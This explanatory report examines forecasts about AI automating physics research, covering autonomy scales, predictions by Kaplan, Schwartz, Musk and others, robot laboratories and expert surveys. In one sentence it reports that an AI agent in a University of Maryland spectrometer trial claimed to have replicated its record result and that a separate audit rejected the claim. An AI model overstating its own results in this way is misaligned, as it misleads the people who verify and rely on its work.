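# When could AI and robots automate experimental science and physics research?

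## What counts as automating experimental science?

Automating experimental science means having machines do some or all of the work of deciding what to investigate, setting up the apparatus, taking measurements and drawing conclusions. Machines have done parts of this work for decades, such as changing samples and logging detector readings overnight. In the 2020s, AI systems have begun to make some of the decisions as well, and some people forecast that they will take over research as a whole. Jared Kaplan, a physicist who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, has made such a forecast about physics.

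*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (Ross King, 2026) traces the goal of automating science back to DENDRAL, a Stanford program of the 1960s and 1970s that inferred the structure of molecules from chemical measurements, and to BACON, which recovered known scientific laws from numerical data. In 1990, Jan Żytkow and colleagues became the first to let an AI system control laboratory equipment directly. King's group later built the robots Adam and Eve, which ran biological experiments and used the results to choose the next ones.

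*Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (Le Houx, 2026) defines automation as the computerised execution of predefined tasks, and autonomy as the ability to decide which tasks to execute based on the results. By these definitions, a machine can be fast, precise and highly automated without having any autonomy. Le Houx's example is a robot that changes samples a hundred times a second by following a rigid script.

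### From question to result

An experimental project has roughly six stages: choosing a question, designing an experiment, building the apparatus, running and repairing it, analysing the data and interpreting the result. The stages overlap, and a team that finds a fault during analysis may have to go back to work on the apparatus. Every stage involves thinking, manual work and waiting, but the proportions vary widely.

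Two projects illustrate the range of scale in experimental physics. One is a measurement of the gravitational constant, G, at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the United States. It is a benchtop experiment, which a small group builds and runs in a single laboratory. The other is the search for the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. The collider is a ring 27 kilometres in circumference that smashes accelerated particles together so that detectors can record what comes out.

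The question at NIST came from a disagreement between measurements of G, the constant that sets the strength of gravity. The best experiments report uncertainties of about one part in 100,000, yet their results differ by as much as five parts in 10,000. Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues (2022), in *Design of electrostatic feedback for an experiment to measure G*, list three possible reasons: physicists do not fully understand gravity, some experiments contain a hidden technical fault, or experimenters have underestimated their uncertainties. The team decided to repeat an old experiment with different people in a different place, and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), near Paris, lent its apparatus. Apart from the shipping, all of this was thinking and negotiation. For the Higgs boson, theorists supplied the question in 1964, but the experiment had to wait for technology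 and money, and CERN's governing council did not approve the collider until 1994.

NIST inherited most of its experiment's design. Four small masses sit on a disk that hangs from a thin metal strip. Four larger masses outside pull the disk round, and the twist of the strip gives G. The symmetrical layout makes the pull of outside masses fall off with the fifth power of their distance, so other objects moving in the laboratory don't disturb the reading much. The NIST group had to design a new control system, which applies voltages to hold the disk still against the pull of the larger masses. The voltage gives a second measurement of G based on different physics, and if the two agree, a mistake in either is less likely. This design work was thinking, much of it the kind a person does at a computer. The collider's designers also worked largely by calculation and simulation, but they had to build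 and test prototype magnets and detector parts before they could settle the design.

Manual work dominates the building stage. Schlamminger's group reassembled the French mechanics and made nearly all the electronics and software itself. Scientific American's *One scientist’s 10-year quest to calculate the strength of gravity* reports that the team also replaced the disk with one whose top and bottom were perfectly parallel. At CERN, factories produced 1,232 main bending magnets, each about 15 metres long, and crews installed them underground. The first beam went round in September 2008, fourteen years after the approval, and anyone who wanted to study the collisions spent most of that time waiting.

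Running an experiment involves a different kind of waiting. The NIST pendulum has a natural frequency of 1.25 thousandths of a hertz, so one swing takes about 13 minutes, and software cannot shorten it. The team measured with copper masses and then with sapphire ones to check that the material made no difference. It also found a previously undescribed disturbance, in which a tiny temperature difference twisted the pendulum by acting through the thin gas left in the vacuum chamber. At the collider, a faulty electrical connection damaged dozens of magnets nine days after the first beam, and repairs took more than a year. The machine then had to run for long periods because only about one collision in several billion produces a Higgs boson. Electronics discarded almost all the other collisions within moments. In Le Houx's terms, this was automation with very little autonomy, because physicists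 had set the selection rules beforehand.

Analysis is mostly thinking and computing, with precautions against self-deception. As NIST recounted in April 2026, Stephan Schlamminger asked a colleague to subtract a secret number from the recorded weights of some of the masses, so that nobody could steer the result towards the French value. In 2022 he was about to open the envelope containing the number when he realised he had overlooked an effect of air pressure, and he did not open it until July 2024. The collider teams also hid the decisive part of their data from themselves until they had fixed their methods.

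The NIST value was lower than the French one, by 0.0235 per cent according to NIST and by 0.0281 per cent according to the abstract of the published paper, *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026). Interpreting the result took almost two more years, and the cause of the gap is still unknown. Schlamminger told The Debrief (*Sealed in an Envelope for a Decade, Another Surprise in the Quest*) that the gas effect probably does not account for all of it. Physicists at CERN also needed more data after announcing a new particle in July 2012 before they could say with confidence that it behaved like a Higgs boson.

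A faster thinker might have shortened the decade at NIST. An earlier warning about air pressure might have saved much of the time between 2022 and 2024, and Schlamminger himself advises anyone with six years to measure G to spend the first four thinking about how to do it. But someone would still have had to machine the disk, change the masses and wait for the pendulum.

### Assistants, agents, laboratories and scientists

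Most of the recent forecasts rest on progress in language models. A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that produces text, code and reasoning. On its own, it can only return an answer. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (Reed, Daly and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a language model equipped with tools, access to files and a persistent working loop. The model writes a command or code, ordinary software executes it, and the model uses the output to write the next step. An agent can operate a laboratory instrument this way if the instrument accepts commands from a computer.

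King divides scientific AI into four kinds of system. An AI scientific assistant helps with particular tasks, such as searching the literature or analysing data, under close human direction. An agentic scientific system plans and carries out multi-step computational research. It may generate an idea, write and run code to test it and draft a report, all without doing physical experiments.

In a self-driving laboratory, automated equipment carries out an experiment, software analyses the result and picks the next experiment, and the cycle repeats within a range that people have set. Engineers call this a closed loop because no person intervenes between one result and the next experiment. King's examples include A-Lab, which makes inorganic materials.

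King reserves the term "AI scientist" for a system that uses existing knowledge to form hypotheses, designs experiments that could distinguish between them, runs those experiments physically or computationally, and then revises its hypotheses, with a stated degree of autonomy. He distinguishes this from a self-driving laboratory, which can find the best recipe for a catalyst without any hypothesis about why the recipe works. He also excludes some systems that are called AI scientists. For example, he classifies The AI Scientist, a program that takes machine-learning research from an idea to a finished manuscript, as an agentic system.

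King has a stake in these definitions, since under them his own robot, Adam, is the first AI scientist. His distinction is still useful, because a system can complete a research paper without testing anything in the physical world. He also acknowledges that the categories overlap.

### Levels of autonomy

To compare systems of different kinds, King proposes six levels, which measure how much people intervene in the scientific process.

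| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No scientific autonomy | Performs only the calculations, searches or transformations that someone requests | Formulate the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
| 1: Task autonomy | Performs one bounded task, such as analysing data | Define the task, provide the inputs and interpret the result |
| 2: Workflow autonomy | Combines several tasks and may propose hypotheses or experiments | Control the programme and step in repeatedly to select, approve or pass on information |
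| 3: Closed-loop autonomy | Selects and executes experiments, analyses them and updates a model, within a predefined question and experimental space | Specify the objective, the available actions and the boundaries |
| 4: Research-programme autonomy | Formulates subsidiary questions and hypotheses, designs and executes experiments, and communicates conclusions within a broad domain | Specify high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
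| 5: Open-ended autonomy | Identifies important problems, creates new concepts and experimental methods, and executes long programmes | Do not intervene in the discovery process |

Of the six stages of a project, level 3 covers running an experiment and analysing it. Level 4 adds much of the design and interpretation, and the system chooses the main question only at level 5. Building the apparatus has no clear place on the scale, which concerns decisions more than physical work. That omission may matter little for chemistry on standard equipment, but it matters a good deal in physics, where a new question often needs a new instrument. Reed and colleagues judge that automating the construction of new experiments is "currently out of reach".

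A system's level measures its autonomy, not the quality of its work. King insists that anyone reporting a system's autonomy should separately report how well it performs, how many fields it can work in, how often it errs and how important its discoveries are. A level 3 laboratory might find a valuable new material within the narrow range people gave it, while a level 5 system might choose its own problems for years and produce only trivial or mistaken work. A very able system may also be rated at a low level because law or safety requires close supervision.

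Some scales combine independence with scientific ability. *Scaling Laws in Scientific Discovery with AI and Robot Scientists* (2025) also has levels 0 to 5, but its level 3 is a partner with the ability of an undergraduate or master's student, and its level 5 outperforms humans. A system that works independently but is bad at science would not fit on such a scale.

Even scales that measure independence can assign different levels to similar laboratories. Le Houx puts the self-driving laboratory at level 5, the top of his scale, which he wrote for large shared facilities such as neutron and X-ray sources. King's description of level 3 fits the same kind of laboratory, and *Perspectives for self-driving labs in synthetic biology* (2022) also places it at level 3. The scale in *AutoResearch AI* (2026) ends at level 4, and the paper finds that systems at levels 1 and 2, where people lead the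 work or verify it, currently dominate. A forecast of "level 5 science" is therefore hard to interpret unless the forecaster names the scale.

### Four claims inside one forecast

"AI will automate physics" can mean at least four things. The first is that AI will be able to do the tasks that physicists do, which a trial can settle. The second is that laboratories will adopt such systems, which depends on cost, trust, equipment and rules as well as ability. The third is replacement, meaning that AI will do most of the work that institutions now employ people to do. The fourth is that discovery will speed up, and the evidence for that would have to be more results or earlier ones.

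An experiment by Reed and colleagues at the University of Maryland shows how much these can differ. Their spectrometer uses defects in diamond to detect magnetic signals from a minute sample of water. Setting it up from an uncalibrated state takes an expert about ten hours of focused attention. The group gave an AI agent control of the hardware, a list of safety limits and an eight-step procedure with no settings filled in. The agent completed the setup without supervision and reached its first scored measurement after 3.2 hours.

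A second laboratory with a similar spectrometer may not adopt an agent at all, because its director may refuse to let one near the only working instrument. Le Houx considers full autonomy an unacceptable risk at national facilities because the consequences of failure there are so serious and users' experiments vary so widely. Even if the director agrees, the expert who used to do the calibration still has a job, because someone must choose the measurement, set the limits and check the output. In the Maryland trial, a separate audit rejected the agent's claim to have replicated its record result. Across their six case studies, Reed and colleagues found that human verification had generally replaced technical work as the slowest step. If the project then waits four months for a sample, or runs for ten years like the measurement of G, the hours saved on calibration will not make the result arrive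 any sooner.

Some of these claims could also be true while others are false in other combinations. Reed and colleagues say that agents let them quickly test whether an idea is worth pursuing, which used to take days or weeks of coding and laboratory work. People still direct the research and are responsible for it, they say. If this holds beyond their laboratory, agents could speed up physics without replacing physicists.

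## Who has predicted that AI will take over physics research, and by when?

Jared Kaplan expects AI to replace physicists as well as speed up their work, and he has given dates for this. As a graduate student at Harvard in the 2000s, he worked with the theorist Nima Arkani-Hamed on scattering amplitudes, which give the probabilities of the possible outcomes when particles collide. He left physics for AI in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

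In June 2024 Kaplan gave an online talk, *Human Level AI by 2030?*, to Strings, a string theory conference held at CERN that year. In the abstract, he called it "plausible" that AI systems would be better than humans at theoretical physics research by the end of the decade (Kaplan, 2024).

Kaplan went further in January 2026, when Natalie Wolchover (2026) asked particle physicists past and present about the future of their field for *Is Particle Physics Dead, Dying, or Just Hard?*, a column in Quanta Magazine. He gave "like a 50% chance" that AI would mostly replace theoretical physicists in two or three years. He said AI would be generating papers as good as those of Arkani-Hamed or Edward Witten, another leading theorist, "pretty autonomously". He also said that if a collider is being built in ten years, AI, not humans, will be building it, so he thought the field's plans on that timescale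 were "kind of irrelevant".

Kaplan's 2024 forecast was that AI would do theoretical physics better than people. His 2026 forecast was about AI replacing physicists, which also requires physicists and their employers to change how they work. The later forecast also has an earlier deadline, two or three years from the interview, which means January 2028 to January 2029. It is unclear how much more confident he had become, because "plausible" might mean a 10 per cent chance or a 60 per cent one.

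Kaplan's stated reason is the speed of progress in AI. He told Wolchover that he changed fields because it seemed plausible that AI would advance faster than almost any science in history. That is a reason to expect large changes soon, but not enough to arrive at a figure of two or three years. He would also need some measure of how well AI does physics now, how fast it is improving and how good it must be to match a leading theorist, and he gives none in the published interview.

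He also has a commercial interest. Anthropic sells access to AI models, and customers and investors will pay more if they expect those models to do expert research. But he has done the kind of research he expects AI to take over, and he presumably sees Anthropic's models before outsiders do. Readers of the interview cannot tell how much of his confidence comes from knowledge and how much from his position.

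### What would prove Kaplan right or wrong

Kaplan's remarks contain separate predictions about papers, theorists and colliders, and any of them could come true without the others.

Kaplan gave no separate date or probability for the prediction about papers, but it comes straight after the 50 per cent forecast, so he probably meant the same two or three years. Physicists have no objective scale for the quality of a paper, so 4gravitons' *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological* (2026), a post on a physics blog, suggests a subjective test. Many physicists look forward to Witten's papers because they find them clear, inspiring and very rarely mistaken. AI would pass if it could reliably write papers that physicists valued as much for the same reasons.

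Specialists could check Kaplan's prediction in January 2029 by judging a set of unsigned papers. He would be wrong if they still ranked the AI's work well below that of leading theorists. He might also be wrong if the best AI papers had needed a physicist to pick the problem and repair the argument, but "pretty autonomously" is vague enough to describe anything from level 2 to level 4 on King's scale.

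Whether AI has "replaced" theorists by January 2029 depends on what the word means, and 4gravitons distinguishes several meanings. Universities could cut posts because AI does the work, which employment figures would show. Theorists could keep their posts but have AI do most of their research, which might show up in a survey of how they spend their time. People outside universities, such as wealthy enthusiasts who pay for an "AI physicist", could also publish so many good papers that theorists have nothing left they want to do.

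Kaplan's prediction is hard to refute because he gave it a 50 per cent chance. If most theorists are still doing their own research in 2029, he can fairly reply that he gave that outcome even odds. Such a forecast can only be tested by collecting many forecasts by the same person and counting how often the predicted events happen. Kaplan also gave one probability for "two or three years", although the chance should be higher for three years than for two.

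The collider prediction comes due in January 2036 and will be true or false only if someone is building a collider then. CERN physicists want to build the Future Circular Collider in a 91-kilometre tunnel, but Wolchover reports that formal approval and funding commitments will not come before 2028. If CERN approved it that year and construction took as long as it did for the Large Hadron Collider, it would still be under construction in 2036. American physicists hope for a collider that uses muons, heavier relatives of the electron. Developing the technology and building that machine would take about 30 years, so construction may not have started by 2036. China has chosen a much cheaper, lower-energy machine, and Kaplan did not say whether one of that size would count.

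He also did not define "building." When people say that physicists built the Large Hadron Collider, they include the factories that made the magnets and the crews that installed them. Replying to a reader's comment, the blog 4gravitons said that AI could build a collider in the same sense, by hiring contractors, but that Kaplan could easily have meant robots. Hiring contractors would require AI to settle the design, place the orders and manage the schedule while people worked in the tunnel. Building with robots would also require machines to dig the tunnel and install the magnets. Kaplan's remark that humans won't be building it fits robots better, but he gave Wolchover no evidence about construction robots.

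To judge Kaplan's prediction in January 2036, an observer would have to look at who makes the engineering decisions and who does the physical work. If people still do both, Kaplan is wrong. If AI runs the project but thousands of people carry it out, his supporters and critics could both claim to be right.

Kaplan's view that ten-year plans are irrelevant holds only if his collider prediction is nearly certain. He stated that prediction flatly, without a probability. If it had only a 50 per cent chance of coming true, like the forecast about theorists, CERN would still have to plan for people building the machine before anyone knew whether they would need to.

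### Other forecasts about physics

Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, predicted in March 2026 that language models will surpass human intelligence in five years, which means by March 2031. He was speaking in a career-advice session for young physicists at the American Physical Society's Global Physics Summit in Denver. Chua (2026), in *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?*, reports that Schwartz used a model's number of parameters, the numerical values it adjusts during training, as a proxy for its intelligence. Schwartz told the audience that the machines were growing roughly tenfold each year and that people "are not growing much smarter".

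A model that grew tenfold every year for five years would be 100,000 times larger. But a model with 100,000 times as many parameters need not be 100,000 times better at physics, or even better at every part of it. To get a date from the trend, Schwartz would also need to know how many parameters a model needs to be as intelligent as a person, and Chua reports no such figure. Schwartz's five-year prediction is therefore closer to an expert's guess than to a calculation. It is also about intelligence in general, so people would have to agree on a test before anyone could say in 2031 whether he was right.

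Schwartz was more optimistic about discovery, saying that physics could have 10,000 Einsteins a century instead of one if AI augments human talent. However, he also suggested that some long-standing problems, such as finding a theory of everything, may be beyond human understanding, as chess is beyond cats. In that case, AI might solve them without any physicist being able to follow the solution.

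Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, who spoke next and in a personal capacity, disagreed. He argued that asking questions is the essence of good physics and that, so far, only humans do it. He said that language models give the consensus answer to a hard question, whereas physicists do their best work by giving a different one. But Chua reports that Schwartz and Ginsberg independently predicted that AI may learn to ask good questions within the next decade. Choosing important questions separates level 5 from level 4 on King's scale, so they were forecasting about the part of research that people would expect to keep longest. The forecast is cautious, because "may" doesn't commit either man to a probability.

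Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, predicted an earlier date for physics. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) reports that he presented Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. R&D World quotes him as saying that Grok "might discover new physics next year" and would "almost certainly" have done so within two years. Scientific American also gave the end of 2026 as the possible date. The two-year period for his more confident prediction ends in July 2027.

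It is unclear what would fulfil Musk's prediction, because "new physics" has a narrow meaning and a broad one. Particle physicists use it for particles or forces beyond the known ones, and experiments at the Large Hadron Collider have found none. An AI system could propose such a particle, but an experiment would be needed to show that it exists. If Musk meant any new result in theoretical physics, a single original formula might be enough.

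Musk was promoting a product, and his record on dates is poor. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". Fortune (2024) warned that his forecasts are often premature, especially for things he is trying to sell, citing self-driving Teslas and flights to Mars. In August 2026, after that date had passed, King wrote that no existing system matches the breadth, depth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist.

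### An AI discovery worthy of a Nobel prize

Several researchers have set dates for AI to make a great discovery, which could happen long before AI takes over a field. Many of them refer to a target that Hiroaki Kitano, a biologist who heads Sony AI, first proposed in 2016. In *Nobel Turing Challenge*, Kitano (2021) called for AI scientists that can do research autonomously, make major discoveries and "win a Nobel Prize by 2050". The prize symbolises the quality of the work, since only living people and organisations can receive one. Kitano did not estimate how likely anyone was to meet the target.

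Kitano argued for it by analogy with games. Early AI researchers thought brute-force search would never master chess, but programs using massive computation later beat the best players at chess and Go. Kitano proposed that AI scientists should likewise generate and test as many hypotheses as possible, including ones that look unpromising, because some will turn out to matter. He acknowledged that science is harder to search than a game, which has exact rules and a finite number of positions. The possible hypotheses may be infinite, scientific descriptions are often imprecise, and testing an idea usually takes a slow and expensive experiment. He thought technology could make these difficulties manageable.

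His plan begins with biomedicine. Biological processes depend on interactions between molecules, so a machine can write many hypotheses in the same form and test them with similar equipment. That is much harder in physics, where one hypothesis may require a torsion pendulum and the next a collider. Success in biology by 2050 would therefore meet the challenge without showing that AI could do experimental physics.

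The challenge could also be met without a takeover. Kitano says explicitly that it does not imply that AI will make all major discoveries. The goal is a system that makes them continuously, can choose its own research topics and can explain its results. He would consider this practically achieved when the Nobel committee had to worry about whether a possible winner was human. King, who helps to organise the challenge, has a stricter standard. He would require the system to contribute the decisive idea itself, work at a high and documented level of autonomy, and produce a result that survives independent checking, and to do so on more than one problem.

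King's survey of August 2026 describes progress towards the 2050 target as "ahead of schedule". He gives no new date and no dates for his milestones, so nobody can check how far ahead it is. He argues that machines can now perform the separate parts of science and that the main remaining problem is joining them. But he also says that present systems rarely invent new experimental technologies or decide which problems are important. Both abilities matter a great deal for physics. He notes that new instruments, such as the telescope and the particle accelerator, have often made the great advances in physics possible.

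Sam Rodriques, the head of the AI research laboratory FutureHouse, said that AI could make a Nobel-worthy discovery "by 2030 at the latest", according to Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?*, which Nature first published in October 2025. He expects AI to progress from helping with particular tasks to developing and evaluating its own hypotheses, and finally to asking its own questions and performing its own experiments. FutureHouse is trying to build systems of that last kind, so Rodriques, like Kaplan, is forecasting the success of his own project. He named materials science and diseases such as Alzheimer's as the most promising areas for a breakthrough.

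King told the same reporter that AI systems would almost certainly become good enough to win Nobel prizes, and that the question was whether it would take 50 years or 10. Counting from 2025, that means between 2035 and 2075, and more than half of that range falls after the challenge's deadline. He made his "ahead of schedule" remark ten months later. He may have become more optimistic by then, or he may have been more careful with the reporter.

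Others in the article doubt that current methods will lead to a Nobel-worthy discovery. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, agrees that AI can accelerate science but considers the idea of a Nobel-worthy discovery without human scientists hype. He argues that researchers draw on lived experience of the world, which AI has only indirectly through data. Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California thinks AI will need to evaluate and adjust its own reasoning. She expects Nobel-worthy discoveries to remain distant if language models keep drawing attention away from other AI research.

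Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI had measurements to support his doubts. He and his colleagues tested 57 AI agents and found that they completed particular scientific tasks about 70 per cent of the time, but whole projects, from the idea through the experiment and analysis to a full report, only 1 per cent of the time. Good results on single tasks therefore did not mean that AI could do research on its own. The gap could arise because an agent must succeed at every step to finish a project. If a project has 13 steps and an agent has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding at each, independently of the others, it will finish about 1 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, it would finish about half its projects. A modest improvement on single tasks could thus produce a sudden jump in completed projects, so the 1 per cent figure, which is at least a year old, is weak evidence that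 a breakthrough is far away.

Even if Rodriques is right, people may not know it in 2030. Bengt Nordén, a former chair of the Nobel Committee for Chemistry, looks for discoveries that are useful, have a large impact and open the way to further understanding. Other scientists may need years to show that a result meets those criteria.

### Robots for experimental work

Dated forecasts are rarer for experiments than for theory. One comes from Ilke Arslan, a physicist by training who helps to lead research on autonomous discovery at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. Argonne's article *Inside Argonne’s push toward autonomous scientific discovery* paraphrases her as estimating that humanoid robots might be carrying out laboratory experiments in 10 to 15 years. The article is undated, but AZoM, a materials-science website, had a copy online by July 2026. If she made the estimate that year,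 it would mean between 2036 and 2041.

Arslan's estimate is about when such robots might exist, not how many laboratories would buy them or how well they would work. A robot that can carry test tubes might still be unable to align a laser or find a leak in a vacuum chamber. The Argonne equipment she showed the writer was a robot arm on a rail that moved solutions into measuring instruments. The laboratory hopes its platforms will accelerate discovery by tens or hundreds of times, but according to the same article, the whole system does not yet work faster than a human scientist, although it has the advantage of being able to run all night.

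If Arslan's dates are right, they also count against one reading of Kaplan's collider prediction, that robots will do the physical construction. Installing and connecting magnets in a tunnel would take at least as much dexterity as handling test tubes in a tidy room. Her earliest date for a robot that can do the laboratory work is roughly when Kaplan expects AI to be building colliders. However, construction robots need not look human, and specialised machines might arrive sooner.

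Ian Foster, who leads the Argonne programme with Arslan, does not expect laboratories to employ fewer people. He thinks the staff's expertise will change and more science will get done. He and Kaplan could both be right about what machines will be able to do and still disagree about whether those machines will replace people.

In May 2026, Argonne National Laboratory announced funding for RoSA, a project to develop a robotic scientific assistant. Its researchers will compare fixed, humanoid and hybrid robots in a virtual laboratory. The researchers hope to show within a year that robots can complete laboratory tasks five times more efficiently, according to Gail Pieper, who writes for Argonne. They would then have to repeat the result with real equipment.

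Some researchers predict a change in experimental work without giving a date. *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence*, a February 2026 paper, argues that closed-loop systems will "likely define the next epoch of the scientific method". People would do less manual work and spend more time framing questions, interpreting results and overseeing the ethics. The paper also gives no measure of when this epoch has begun, so its prediction can't be checked.

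### Goals of governments and companies

Governments and companies set targets for what they will try to do, and they may choose ambitious dates to attract money or staff, so their targets should not be read as forecasts.

The US government's main programme of this kind is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy, which leads it, aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. The government could reach this goal without replacing any physicists. Officials would have to decide how to measure productivity and impact, since the number of papers could double while the number of important discoveries stayed the same. According to King, a related White House report from 2026, *Science: A New Golden Age*, calls for ambitious missions and for infrastructure that can use AI, data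 and automation on a national scale.

OpenAI has a narrower target. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, meaning an AI system that does research to improve AI models. Such a system could do most of its work on computers, where experiments are programs it can run by itself. OpenAI could therefore meet its target without automating any physics experiments.

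The table lists these forecasts and goals. Where someone gave a number of years, the date counts from when that person spoke.

| Who | When | Event | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | June 2024 | AI is better than humans at theoretical physics research | End of the decade | "Plausible" |
| Kaplan, to Wolchover | January 2026 | AI mostly replaces theoretical physicists | January 2028 to January 2029 | 50% |
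| Kaplan, to Wolchover | January 2026 | AI writes papers as good as Witten's, "pretty autonomously" | Probably the same | None of its own |
| Kaplan, to Wolchover | January 2026 | AI, not humans, builds any collider then under construction | January 2036 | None; stated flatly |
| Schwartz | March 2026 | Language models surpass human intelligence | March 2031 | None |
| Schwartz and Ginsberg | March 2026 | AI asks good questions in physics | By 2036 | "May" |
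| Musk | April 2024 | AI is smarter than any one human | About the end of 2025 | "Probably" |
| Musk | July 2025 | Grok discovers new physics | End of 2026; July 2027 | "Might"; "almost certainly" |
| Kitano | 2021 | AI makes Nobel-quality discoveries autonomously | 2050 | Goal |
| Rodriques | October 2025 | AI makes a Nobel-worthy discovery | 2030 at the latest | None |
| King | October 2025 | AI is good enough to win Nobel prizes | 2035 to 2075 | Almost certain |
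| Arslan | By July 2026 | Humanoid robots carry out laboratory experiments | About 2036 to 2041 | "Might" |
| Argonne's RoSA team | May 2026 | Robots do laboratory tasks five times more efficiently | About May 2027 | Goal |
| Genesis Mission | November 2025 | American science and engineering double their productivity and impact | About 2035 | Goal |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | OpenAI has an automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Goal |

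## What do surveys and forecasting panels expect?

Surveys and forecasting panels collect many people's answers to the same question, so their results depend less than Kaplan's forecast on what one person knows or stands to gain. The largest cover AI in general. The dates they predict are relevant to experimental physics only if the question includes physical work, and several of the best-known questions exclude most of it.

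### AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, began a series of surveys of AI researchers in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first. That survey went to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. It asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts also told respondents to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

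"Every task" includes aligning a laser, machining a disk for a pendulum and finding a leak in a vacuum chamber. A machine that met the definition could therefore do everything people do in a physics experiment, and more cheaply. The question does not cover whether people would adopt such machines or be replaced by them.

The surveys also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation ("full automation of labour"). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) reports the 2023 results. The latest survey dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. The table gives the year by which the respondents' combined forecast reaches a 50 per cent probability.

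| Year of survey | Respondents | High-level machine intelligence | All occupations automatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2024 respondents put full automation 56 years after high-level machine intelligence. These dates are hard to reconcile, because an occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Portfolio reports that the researchers do not know why the gap is so large, but think the different definitions and wording may explain part of it. Perhaps "every occupation" makes people picture a particular plumber or surgeon, while "every task" makes them think about the general trend in AI, but that is a guess.

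For physics, the same survey therefore suggests 2042 at the latest if running an experiment counts as a set of tasks, but 2098 at the latest if being an experimental physicist counts as an occupation. Both dates are for the last task or occupation that machines master, so they could master physics much earlier, though the survey can't be used to estimate how much earlier.

The forecasts have also been unstable. The predicted date for high-level machine intelligence barely moved between 2016 and 2022, then came 12 years closer in a single year, after ChatGPT had made language models familiar. A single date also leaves out how wide the range of uncertainty is. In 2023, the combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047.

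Only about 10 per cent of the people AI Impacts invited to the latest survey responded. The researchers think the survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences and in the journal from which it drew its names. Those staff may expect faster progress, as Kaplan does. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published.

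Some questions concerned particular abilities, such as those of truck drivers and surgeons in the 2016 survey. Surgery resembles laboratory work in that it takes skilled hands and a quick response to surprises, but surgeons mostly use existing instruments, whereas a physicist may have to build a new one. In 2023, the milestones that respondents thought at least 50 per cent likely by 2028 included building a payment website from scratch, writing a new song that could pass as a popular musician's, and downloading and fine-tuning a language model, none of which requires physical work.

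### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. Its 339 experts are computer scientists, economists, people working in the AI industry and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", whose predictions of world events were unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. LEAP has no separate category for experimental scientists.

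In April and May 2026, the panel forecast when artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every "primarily non-physical occupation", on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system may cost up to five times as much as the human labour.

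This definition covers a theoretical physicist's job but might not cover an experimentalist's, depending on how much of the week they spend working on apparatus. Even if it did, only the non-physical tasks would count. AI could meet the definition by designing experiments, writing control software and analysing data better than nearly all professionals, while people still did all the building and repairs.

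The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047.

The experts' often-quoted 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. They put the chance of that at 80 per cent, so the overall chance by 2050 is only 40 per cent. The overall chance reaches 50 per cent in about 2057, when the conditional chance is 62.5 per cent, halfway between the 50 per cent for 2050 and the 75 per cent for 2065. These figures are rough because they combine the medians of separate answers.

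In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts also forecast what share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine would be "AI-engaged" in 2030, meaning that their abstracts contain at least one of a list of AI keywords. They expected about 30 per cent, up from 3 per cent in 2022, though the middle half of their answers ran from 15 to 50 per cent. Those with high forecasts thought AI would suit particle physics and astrophysics, which produce a lot of data. Some with low forecasts doubted that theorists would use it much, or thought that authors would stop mentioning AI once everyone used it.

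That question is only a loose measure of adoption. A paper would count the same whether a physicist used a neural network to sort collisions or handed a whole experiment to an agent. If AI became as ordinary as a spreadsheet, the count could fall while physicists relied on AI more.

Another question, about drugs discovered with AI, comes closer to laboratory work, though it does not require AI to run any tests. Experts expected these drugs to bring in 5 per cent of the sales of newly approved American drugs in 2030 and 25 per cent in 2040. Those who gave low figures often pointed out that approval usually takes more than ten years, however quickly the molecule is found. The same distinction between finding a candidate and physically testing it applies to a physicist who has a promising design but no apparatus.

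When the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts an open question about the main cognitive limitations of AI, their answers included AI's limited ability to act through robots. The institute has since also surveyed the panel about robotics. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes its survey wave on research and development, which was about AI improving AI.

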